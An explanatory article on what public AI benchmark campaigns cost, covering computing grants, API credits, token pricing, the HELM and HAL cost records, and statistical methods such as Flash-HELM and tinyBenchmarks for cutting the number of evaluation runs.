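# Computing grants, shared academic GPUs and the cost of public AI model evaluation

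## What a public evaluation campaign runs and who supplies the computing

In a public evaluation campaign, one group runs many AI models on the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) and publishes the results for anyone to use. Universities and non-profits that run these campaigns depend on shared machine time, credits from AI companies and fairly small sums of money. How much of each they can get largely determines which models appear in the results.

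A university group might have a benchmark of 1,000 questions and a list of twenty models. The group sends every question to every model, grades the 20,000 answers and posts a table with twenty rows. A run is one pass of one model, in one configuration, through all 1,000 questions, so this plan has twenty runs. Testing one of the models at both a low and a high reasoning setting would add a twenty-first. Coverage is the share of planned combinations of model and benchmark that the group actually ran. If two models fail for technical reasons and the group publishes eighteen rows, its coverage is 90%.

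Models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and companies charge by the token. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the cost accounts in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). At 500 tokens per question and 2,000 per answer, a run of 1,000 questions would cost $21. Models that reason at length before answering write far more. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested twenty models on competition mathematics, and the average query used 15,434 tokens, nearly all of them output. At that length, the same 1,000 questions would cost a little over $150.

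Some benchmarks set tasks instead of questions, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or finding a product on a shopping site. The model then works as an agent, taking many steps and calling tools like a web browser or a command line. A rollout is one attempt at one task, including all its steps and tool calls. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and decides when it stops. A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and scaffold together. A rollout often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*), so groups may set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt.

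Grading a model's answers can cost more than producing them. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text has to be read, so many groups use another model, called a judge model, to grade it. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, used a jury of several judge models. It estimated that testing Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, would cost $43 for producing the answers and $772 for grading them. Both figures are upper bounds, because *MedHELM* priced every output at its maximum permitted length.

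### Three ways to run a model

How the group can run a model depends first on what the developer has released. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A closed model is available only through endpoints (network addresses that accept prompts and return the model's answers) that its developer controls or licenses. Most campaigns have reason to want both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, close enough to make the comparison interesting. A results table without closed models would probably be missing the highest-scoring models.

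An open-weight model can run on GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, in a university or national computing centre. The centre grants the project an allocation, which is a fixed amount of time on a shared machine for a limited period. Allocations are usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour. For each system that needed a local model, *AIProver* (2026) reserved two H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, for three days, or 144 GPU-hours. The systems took different lengths of time to finish, but the full reservation counted as used. The cluster charged in service units rather than dollars, so *AIProver* estimated the cost of each reservation at $990.72, using Amazon's list rate of $6.88 per GPU-hour. At the $3.85 rental rate that *LongCapHarness* (2026) used a few weeks later, the same reservation would cost about $554.

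The twenty-model campaign would need about 775 GPU-hours to produce 20,000 answers. This estimate uses the average rate from the experiment in *Don't Pass@k*, which produced 192,000 answers in 7,445 GPU-hours, or about 140 seconds of GPU time per answer. The average is an unreliable basis for planning because GPU time varied widely between configurations. For 9,600 queries each, the fastest took 48 GPU-hours and the slowest took 894.

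With a commercial endpoint, a company runs the hardware and the group pays for tokens. This is usually the only way for a group to access a closed model. For open-weight models, companies other than the developer also run endpoints.

The remaining possibility is a shared inference service, an endpoint that a university or national laboratory runs on its own GPUs for many research groups. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has offered one since July 2024. *FIRST* (2025) reports that the service had by then handled 8.7 million tasks for 76 users and generated over 10 billion tokens. It accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's endpoints, so researchers can use it with existing software after little change. In Europe, the platform described in *AI4EOSC* (2025) makes models at several computing centres available through a single address. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU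 Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster for the humanities that lets researchers at other institutions use its models without a cluster account, up to a cap on tokens per project.

Using such a service is attractive for a campaign because someone else has already got the model working. But the group can only test the models the service hosts, which at Argonne are open models. The number of tokens a campaign needs can also be a problem. The mathematics experiment alone generated 2.9 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Argonne's service had produced for all its users in more than a year.

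### GPU time, API credits and cash

Support for a campaign comes as GPU time, API credits (prepaid or donated spending on one company's endpoint) or cash. These are quite different for the group receiving them, though a funder might reasonably put a dollar value on each and treat them as equivalent.

A research group cannot run a closed model itself because it has no access to the parameters, so more GPU time does not by itself let the group evaluate more closed models. A computing allocation can help only by covering other work, which frees money to pay for the closed models' answers. For example, *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models infer a user's interests, used about 760 GPU-hours on the group's own H100s to run a judge model on answers from both open-weight models and closed models billed by the token.

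Credits have the opposite limitation. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, credits pay only for the service for which OpenAI issued them, and holders may not transfer them or exchange them for money. Unused credits normally expire after a year. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models and reviews applications once a quarter. Academics, other research organisations and non-profits may apply, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. At the prices above, $1,000 covers 47 runs of the 1,000 questions with short answers, or six with long reasoning, but the credits cannot be used for Anthropic's or Google's models. Anthropic's credits can be much larger, up to $50,000 per project according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, but they come from a programme for scientific research, and a group comparing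 rival models would still need another way to pay for the other companies' models.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets startups spend up to $100,000 of promotional credits on models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI and others through its Bedrock platform. A university group is not a startup, however, and AWS's general terms restrict promotional credits to the services it designates and exclude Marketplace purchases unless AWS authorises them.

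Cash can buy any of this, and it can also pay the people who do the work. Suppose the twenty models are twelve open-weight ones and eight closed ones, two from each of four companies. A generous allocation covers the twelve open-weight models, and credits from one company cover two of the closed ones. The campaign has to pay for the other six. If they all cost as much as GPT-6 Sol and reason at length, running them on a single benchmark costs about $900, which most departments could afford, but running them on 42 benchmarks costs nearly $39,000.

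### HELM's accounts

The best-documented early campaign of this kind is a Stanford group's HELM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The group tested thirty models from twelve organisations on 42 "scenarios", which are roughly individual benchmarks. Until then, developers had mostly tested their models on tasks of their own choosing. The average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's sixteen core scenarios, and two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had not been tested on any of the same datasets. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. The campaign took 4,939 runs, 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens.

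| Access in 2022 | Models | Reported cost per model | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable parameters | 10 | 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours | Together, using clusters at several institutions |
| Commercial endpoint | 17 | $85 to $10,926 | AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI, through credits |
| Private access from the owner | 3 | None given | Anthropic and Microsoft |

The dollar figures are based on the companies' own prices for the tokens used, but Stanford did not have to pay them because the companies donated enough credits to cover their models. Anthropic and Microsoft bore the cost of the three private models. The group ran the open models on the Together Research Computer, which sent jobs to idle GPUs in clusters at several sites. Stanford, ETH Zurich, the Open Science Grid, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Crusoe Cloud contributed the machines. Nearly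 all the computing was donated, and the project also received money from Google, through a collaboration with Stanford, and from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures. Despite Google's funding, HELM does not include Google's strongest models, PaLM and LaMDA, because the group had no access to them.

The lowest cost in HELM's range of $85 to $10,926 was for OpenAI's code-cushman-001, a code model that received only about 60,000 queries, a tenth as many as the text models. The cheapest text model was OpenAI's text-ada-001, which cost $168 for slightly more queries than AI21's J1-Jumbo answered for $10,926. Nearly all of that gap came from the price per million tokens, about 40 cents for text-ada-001 and $33 for J1-Jumbo. The median across the seventeen commercial models was $1,128. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of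 such a benchmark at over $10,000 or over 4,000 GPU-hours for a single model, figures from the top of HELM's range.

The figure of roughly $100,000 for the whole of HELM is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Liang and colleagues give $38,001 for the commercial endpoints and about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open models, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reaches its figure by adding a value for the GPU time. At the $2.50 per H100-hour which that article uses for other benchmarks, the sum would be closer to $90,000. Even that rate overvalues the hardware, since none of it was an H100 and about 4,200 of the hours ran on the RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. The individual GPU-hour entries match their reported total, but the dollar entries come to $43,230. The difference is exactly three of the four identical $1,743 entries for Cohere's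 models, so either one charge covered all four or the total leaves three of them out. None of these totals includes the three private models, which handled 13% of the tokens.

Even with these donations, cost limited what the group could measure. They used at most 1,000 examples per scenario and repeated each test with only three random selections of the worked examples in the prompt, and they warn that some comparisons may not be statistically significant as a result. Perlitz and colleagues later found that far fewer examples would have produced almost the same ranking. A campaign also needs maintainers with enough time, which GPU-hours and credits can't provide. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which mentions the maintainers' lack of time, volunteers look after the code as best they can and add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

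In 2022, evaluation still seemed cheap compared with training, but agent benchmarks have changed this. Three years later, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on an evaluation covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Their mix of support was much the same as in 2022, with cash from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and credits from OpenAI to evaluate its models.

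## Estimating what a campaign will cost

A group can work out most of its bill before the first full run, because nearly every charge is a quantity multiplied by a price. For each model on each benchmark, the estimate is:

cost = tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + judge model + sandbox or GPU time + allowance for failed runs

"Repeats" is the number of times the model attempts every task. The token figures are averages for one attempt. Input tokens include the instructions, the question and, for an agent, its tools' results. Output tokens include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and companies charge for that reasoning even when the endpoint hides it. The judge model has its own token counts and prices, so a jury of three judges roughly triples the judging term. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a rented virtual machine,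 where an agent can run code without damaging anything. The allowance covers runs that crash or turn out to be invalid.

The formula omits salaries, which may be the largest cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

### Measuring tokens in a pilot

The group knows the number of tasks and can look up the prices, so the token counts are the main unknown. It can measure them in a small pilot, running each model on perhaps 25 randomly chosen tasks with exactly the scaffold, reasoning setting and token budget planned for the campaign. Endpoints generally return token counts with each response, so the group only has to save and average them. It should average them separately for each model, because some models reason at far greater length than others, and different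 models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The mean is the right average to use because the company will charge for every attempt, including the few very long ones that can pull the mean well above the typical attempt. The standard error of a pilot's mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, a pilot of 25 tasks has a standard error of 20% of the mean, and the true mean could easily be 40% higher or lower. A pilot of 100 tasks would narrow that range to 20% either way.

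Suppose a question-and-answer benchmark has 1,000 questions, the group wants to run each one four times, and the pilot shows an average of 600 input and 9,000 output tokens per answer. At GPT-6 Sol's October 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each answer costs 0.12 cents for input and 9 cents for output, so the 4,000 answers cost $364.80. A judge model at the same prices, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 300 for each answer, adds $24. Adding 10% for failed runs brings the total to about $428. A single pass without grading or the allowance for failed runs would cost about $91.

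Agent costs are harder to estimate because a simple scaffold resends the whole history of the attempt at every step, and the company charges for all of it as input. If an attempt takes *n* steps, opens with a prompt of *p* tokens and adds *s* tokens of history at each step, the total input is *np* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 40 steps, a 3,000-token prompt and 1,500 new tokens per step, the input is 1.29 million tokens. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the output is only 20,000 tokens. The attempt costs $2.78, including $2.58 for input, before any discount for cached text.

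An agent benchmark with 100 tasks and four repeats needs 400 rollouts, which cost $1,112 at this rate. Running each rollout on a virtual machine for half an hour, at an assumed 20 cents an hour, adds $40. If grading is done by automatic tests, there is no judge cost. Adding 15% for failures brings the estimate to about $1,325 for one model, or $26,500 for twenty similar models.

The number of steps affects the cost most in this example. Doubling it to 80 would nearly quadruple the cost of each rollout, to $10.36. Real agents vary a lot in how they respond to a higher limit. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forecasts about research, such as which papers would gather the most citations, and limited the number of messages an agent could exchange with its environment. When the limit rose from 15 to 30, Claude Opus 4.5's token use more than tripled, while GPT-5.2's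 rose by 37% and GPT-5.1's fell by 11%. A cost estimate based on a pilot with a low limit can therefore be far too low for a campaign with a high one, and no single correction works for every model.

### What HAL cost

HAL is the best public record of what agent campaigns cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, an average of $1.84 each. The costs on their leaderboards show that this average is nearly useless for planning.

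| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs listed | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | All listed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | 22 | $5.03 | $1,609.92 | $9,943 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | 27 | $4.16 | $1,789.67 | $9,933 |
| GAIA (general research questions) | 165 | 23 | $7.80 | $1,686.07 | $7,615 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | 33 | $2.05 | $509.95 | $3,032 |
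| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 21 | $0.12 | $625.13 | $2,202 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 12 | $2.18 | $779.72 | $1,367 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 19 | $0.19 | $77.32 | $558 |

The 157 runs listed for these seven benchmarks cost about $34,650. Of these, 22 used a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, then the most expensive model on the list, and cost $15,853, or 46% of the total. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Including one very expensive model can therefore affect a budget more than the choice of all the cheap ones.

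The scaffold can affect cost just as much. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on Online Mind2Web in two scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct. Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in Browser-Use, where it completed 40% of tasks, and $246 in SeeAct, where it completed 37%. GPT-5 cost $736 in Browser-Use, where it completed 32%, and $171 in SeeAct, where it completed 42%. The most expensive run cost about nine times as much as the least expensive, and most of that gap came from the scaffold. In SeeAct, Sonnet 4 cost about 1.4 times as much as GPT-5, and moving Sonnet 4 to Browser-Use multiplied its cost by another 6.4.

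Higher spending often did not improve scores. On SciCode, o4-mini without tools solved 9.2% of problems for $1.74. The larger o3 with tools matched that score for $111, and Opus 4.1 scored lower for $625.

Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on all the runs they did. Their Sonnet 4 results support that estimate. Four Sonnet 4 runs, covering both scaffolds with and without extra reasoning, cost $3,760 in total. Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, so the same four runs at the same length would have cost about $18,800. A group that already has token counts from a similar model can reasonably use this method instead of running a pilot, though the estimate will be too low if the new model takes many more steps.

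Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, counted about $46,000 in costs for 242 runs on the HAL leaderboard, including one GAIA run that cost $2,829 before caching discounts. The median cost of running one agent through the HAL benchmarks in that analysis was roughly $800. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard had grown to 29,923 rollouts and 54 models by October 2026, with many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark still missing because of the expense.

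### The cost of repeats

Most of HAL's results come from single runs, because Kapoor and colleagues could not afford more. Repeated runs show how much of a score is due to chance, but nearly every term in the formula grows in proportion to the number of runs. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. That is a fair approximation if every run uses the same number of tokens. The $40,000 excludes the work of setting up the benchmarks, which would not grow with more runs.

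A group can reduce the cost by running the most expensive models fewer times. For the seven benchmarks in the table, running every model eight times would cost about $277,000, while running Opus once and the others eight times would cost about $166,000. The drawback is that the most expensive models, which often attract the most interest, would have the least certain scores.

### Benchmarks that need GPUs as well as tokens

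In some benchmarks, the task involves training or running other models, and the group has to pay for that computing even if the agent's tokens are free. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and its PaperBench requires them to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. The Well is a collection of sixteen physics datasets for testing models that simulate things like fluids and supernovae. Testing a model on it means training the model on every dataset, though these are not language models and use no tokens.

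Hugging Face worked out the cost of all three, assuming hourly prices of $1.50 for an A10 (a modest data-centre GPU) and $2.50 for an H100.

| Benchmark | GPU time for one evaluation | GPU cost | Tokens and grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions × 24 hours = 1,800 A10-hours | $2,700 | About $2,800 | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers × 12 hours = 240 A10-hours | $360 | $8,000 + $1,320 | About $9,700 |
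| The Well | 16 datasets × 5 learning rates × 12 hours = 960 H100-hours | $2,400 | None | $2,400 |

The MLE-bench figure is for OpenAI's o1-preview, which used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass. Running six such models three times each would cost nearly $100,000. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the tokens for one pass would cost only $405, but the GPUs would still cost $2,700, so a cheaper model cannot bring the total below that. A current model might well use more tokens than o1-preview did.

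PaperBench has the opposite balance, with nearly all the money going on tokens. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper, and grading with the smaller o3-mini cost $66. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI also made a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of the agent's runs and cuts grading to $10 per paper, for a total of about $4,200 across all the papers. It also measures less, since code can look right and still fail to reproduce a result. Hugging Face rounds the cost of the full version to $9,500, slightly less than the sum of the parts in the table. At that price, eight repeats would cost $76,000 for one agent.

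Testing four model designs on The Well takes 3,840 H100-hours, or $9,600 at $2.50 per hour. The hourly price is the weakest part of this estimate. At the $3.85 rental rate quoted earlier, testing one design would cost about $3,700 instead of $2,400. A group with an allocation should budget in GPU-hours and convert to dollars only when a funder asks for them.

A benchmark's designers can also cap the cost. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five research problems, with up to $10 in model calls and 12 to 24 hours on one GPU per attempt. Three attempts at all five problems can use at most $150 in model calls and 360 GPU-hours, which at the A10 rate comes to $690. The GPT-5 agent stopped improving after about nine hours, so the time limit probably had little effect on its results. A stronger agent might make better use of the remaining hours, and then a fixed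 cap would understate its ability.

### How much to let a model use

The token budget is one of the few terms in the formula that a group can set freely. A low budget saves money but can also lower the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.

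The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback and five without. The feedback told the model after each answer whether it was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the scaffold summarised old material when the history grew too long. Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt, usually far above normal practice.

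| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
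| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains are hard to compare because the budgets increased by such different amounts. Scores on TerminalBench rose little, but its budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, only some models had levelled off. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks, with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens. Scores were still rising for all ten models on the first set and for three of five on the second.

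A group with limited money could keep the usual budget on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro and spend what it saves on FrontierMath. The evidence for a gain on FrontierMath is thin, though, because the study used only twelve of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring also credited a model if any of its answers was right, and part of the gain came from being allowed to try again. A campaign that accepts one answer per attempt might see smaller gains.

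The token budgets also cap the cost. For Humanity's Last Exam, 100 tasks, ten attempts each, six models and 5 million tokens per attempt give a maximum of 30 billion tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, that would cost $60,000 if they were all input tokens and $300,000 if they were all output tokens. The same calculation for all five benchmarks gives a maximum of about 329 billion tokens, over a hundred times the 2.5 billion in HAL's published logs.

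Actual use must have been much lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, only about 3% of attempts reached the limit, and most of the others stopped because the model got the answer right or kept repeating itself. The attempts that reached the limit used 0.9 billion tokens together, so the total is between that and 30 billion. On TerminalBench, about 24% of attempts used the whole budget. A group should have enough money or credits to cover the ceiling, or a way to stop the campaign early, but it should base its forecast on a pilot.

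Published evaluations offer little help in choosing a budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including research papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and found that 57 reported no cost limit and 42 reported no token limit. The original SWE-Bench Pro paper was one of the few exceptions, with a limit of $2 per task. Without such figures, a university group that gets a lower score than the published one cannot tell whether it made a mistake or just had a smaller budget.

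### Why bills rise while prices fall

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *The Price of Progress* from historical token prices and the number of tokens models used on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. They attribute about a factor of three per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen per year.

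The two trends are compatible because they concern different models. Suppose the best model costs $100 to test this year. If both trends continue, a cheaper model will match its score next year for $10 to $20, while testing the new best model will cost $300 to $1,800. A campaign that reports on the newest models will always pay the higher price. It can save money by waiting for price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of o3 after its release, but its results will then be late.

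Much of the increase comes from longer reasoning. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an early-2025 article, gives figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis for seven benchmarks.

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, produced over 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, produced about 5.5 million and cost $109. So o1 produced eight times as many tokens, at roughly three times the cost per token. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent more on twelve reasoning models than on over eighty others.

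Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier also estimated that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think such estimates of the decline are too high for recent models, partly because they track the price per token and leave out the growing number of tokens used. Even at the slower rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, an ability that only a well-funded group can afford to test today will be cheap for everyone to test within a year or two. Cottier argues for paying the high price early because it gives people time to prepare.

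Published evaluation costs tend to lag behind model releases. Ye and colleagues provide one of the more recent itemised breakdowns, covering eleven models, most of them released in 2025. The same set of experiments cost $1,782 for Claude Opus 4.5, $696 for Gemini 3 Pro, $212 for GPT-5.2 and $14 for GPT-5 nano. At the highest message limit, Opus 4.5 reached 41% accuracy, GPT-5.2 reached 40% and Gemini 3 Pro reached 56%. Newer models have since replaced all of these at the frontier, so the figures are a better guide to how much costs vary between models than to the cost of any current model.

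### Where estimates go wrong

The most expensive mistake is probably to budget only for the runs that will appear in the results. Evaluating the eleven models in *Proof of Time* cost about $4,815, but Ye and colleagues put the total cost of developing the benchmark at $11,364. Development like this involves heavy spending before the first official run. An allowance of 10% or 15% is reasonable for an established benchmark with working software, while a group building its own might need to at least double its estimate.

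Established software can fail too. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 testing agents on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The charges looked normal, and only by reviewing the logs did they discover that the scaffold's worked examples included real test tasks. They had to discard the results.

Some failures make a run look cheap. If an endpoint rejects requests because the group is sending too many, a badly written scaffold may give up without reporting an error, and the benchmark will count the task as a wrong answer. The first bill is low, but the group later has to pay to run everything again. In HAL's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, DeepSeek R1 scored zero in one scaffold at a cost of $4.16, while its run in the other cost $147. A gap like that is a good reason to read the logs before publishing.

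It is also easy to mistake the cost of one task for the cost of a whole benchmark. *ResearchGym* lists PaperBench at about $466 in a comparison table, which matches the cost of a single paper ($400 for the rollout and $66 for grading). A group that budgeted that amount for the whole benchmark would receive a bill twenty times as large.

Estimates can be too high as well. HAL's figures for SWE-Agent, one of its software-engineering scaffolds, use full token prices even though the scaffold reused cached text at a discount, so the real charges were lower. Prices also change between the estimate and the run. Kapoor and colleagues dated their price list to 24 September 2025 and published token counts alongside the costs, so anyone can recalculate the bill at current prices.

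## Reducing the number of runs without losing the result

A group can cut its bill by testing each model on fewer questions, at the price of less certain scores. If a model can answer a share *p* of a large pool of questions, and the group tests it on *n* of them at random, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 5 percentage points for 100 questions (√(0.25/100) = 0.05) and 1.6 points for 1,000. The true figure lies within two standard errors about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% means roughly 40% to 60% on 100 questions and 47% to 53% on 1,000. Running ten times as many questions costs ten times as much but makes the range only about three times narrower.

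Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels out in the difference. If both models answer the same *n* questions, and model A alone is right on a share *b* of them and model B alone on a share *c*, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*). Suppose A scores 60% and B scores 55%, with A alone right on 10% of questions and B alone on 5%. With 236 shared questions, the 5-point gap equals two standard errors. With a separate random sample for each model, reaching the same precision would take about 780 questions per model. A campaign that samples questions should therefore give every model the same sample.

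### More tasks or more repeats

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so part of the error comes from the choice of tasks and part from chance within each task. Let *T* be the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and *R* the average variance between attempts at the same task. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error is:

√((*T* + *R*/*k*)/*n*)

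When answers are either right or wrong, *T* and *R* add up to *p*(1 − *p*). A pilot with two attempts per task is enough to estimate them, because *R* is half the share of tasks on which the two attempts disagree. If a model scores 50% and its attempts disagree on 20% of tasks, *R* is 0.10 and *T* is 0.15. One attempt at each of 100 tasks then gives an error of 5 points. Four attempts at each of those tasks reduce the error to 4.2 points, while using the same 400 attempts on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.5 points.

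Money is better spent on new tasks than on repeats, as long as more tasks are available. Repeats make sense when the benchmark has run out of tasks or new ones are expensive to write. The best number of repeats per task is √((*R*/*T*) × (cost of a new task/cost of an attempt)). If a new task costs $50 to write and check, and an attempt costs $2.78, like the agent rollout priced earlier, the best number is three or four.

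Repeats are also the better choice if the group only wants to know how a model does on these 100 tasks. *T* then drops out of the formula, and four attempts per task halve the error from 3.2 points to 1.6.

Some questions can't be answered without repeated runs. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had had a 60% chance of success on every task, its eight-run score would have been under 2%. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally, and a single run would not have shown which were which.

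### Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues used the published scores of 37 models to find out which parts of HELM a group could safely cut. They redrew the benchmark's scenarios at random 1,000 times, did the same for the examples within them, and measured how much the ranking moved. The choice of scenarios could easily change the ranking, but the choice of examples hardly affected it. On this evidence, a group that needs to save money should keep every scenario and use fewer examples from each, rather than follow the common practice of dropping whole datasets.

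The Flash-HELM procedure first runs a new model on a few examples from every scenario to estimate its rank among the models already tested. If the model ranks low, testing stops. If it might be near the top, the procedure adds examples and ranks it again, so most of the computing goes to models near the top, where the ranking matters most.

In the twenty-model campaign, the group could test every model on 50 questions, continue with the best ten to 200 in total, and run only the best four on all 1,000. That takes 5,700 answers instead of 20,000. The cut-offs have to be generous because the standard error at 50 questions is about 7 points. Perlitz and colleagues report much larger savings on HELM, often 100-fold and up to 200-fold, with small changes to the ranking. HELM had more room for cuts because its core scenarios contained about 65,000 examples.

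Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate neighbouring models, and the top two swapped places in 22% of the redrawn versions. For models two places apart, a quarter of the examples was enough to keep such errors under 5% on average. HELM's overall score is the average share of other models that a model beats, so leaving out a low-ranked model to save money can change which model comes first.

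### Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks

Flash-HELM samples examples at random, while Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for questions that can stand in for many others. It needs results from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar patterns of results across those models, and the question nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its anchor. A new model answers only the anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. If three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, and the model gets only the third anchor wrong, its estimated score is 80%.

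The original method used each model's confidence in the correct answer, which contains more information than whether the model was right or wrong, but many commercial endpoints do not return it. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to right-or-wrong results and found that it could fail on unusual models. Its errors were larger for 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, whose strengths did not match those of the models used to form the clusters.

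Their own method borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

1/(1 + exp(−*αθ* + *β*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the question's difficulty, and *α* is how strongly success on that question depends on ability. The full version gives each model several abilities. Maia Polo and colleagues use earlier models' results to fit *α* and *β* for every question, cluster the questions by those values, and pick one question from each cluster as an anchor. They then estimate the new model's *θ* from its answers to the anchors and use it to predict its answers to the other questions.

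For example, a benchmark might have ten questions, all with *α* = 1, of which three are easy (*β* = −1), three are medium (*β* = 0) and four are hard (*β* = 2). A new model answers one of each and gets only the hard one wrong. The ability that best fits this result is about 1.24, which implies a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly, 78% for each medium one and 32% for each hard one. Adding the predictions for the seven unanswered questions to the two correct answers gives 6.3 out of ten, or 63%. The anchor method gives 60%, since the easy and medium clusters hold six of the ten questions. tinyBenchmarks blends the two estimates, relying more on the anchors when there are many of them or when the response model has predicted poorly in the past. An equal blend would give 62%, compared with a raw score of 67% on the three questions.

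### Mid-difficulty tasks for agents

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks that can be cut. Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule for them, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate, 0.21 at 70% and 0.05 at 95%.

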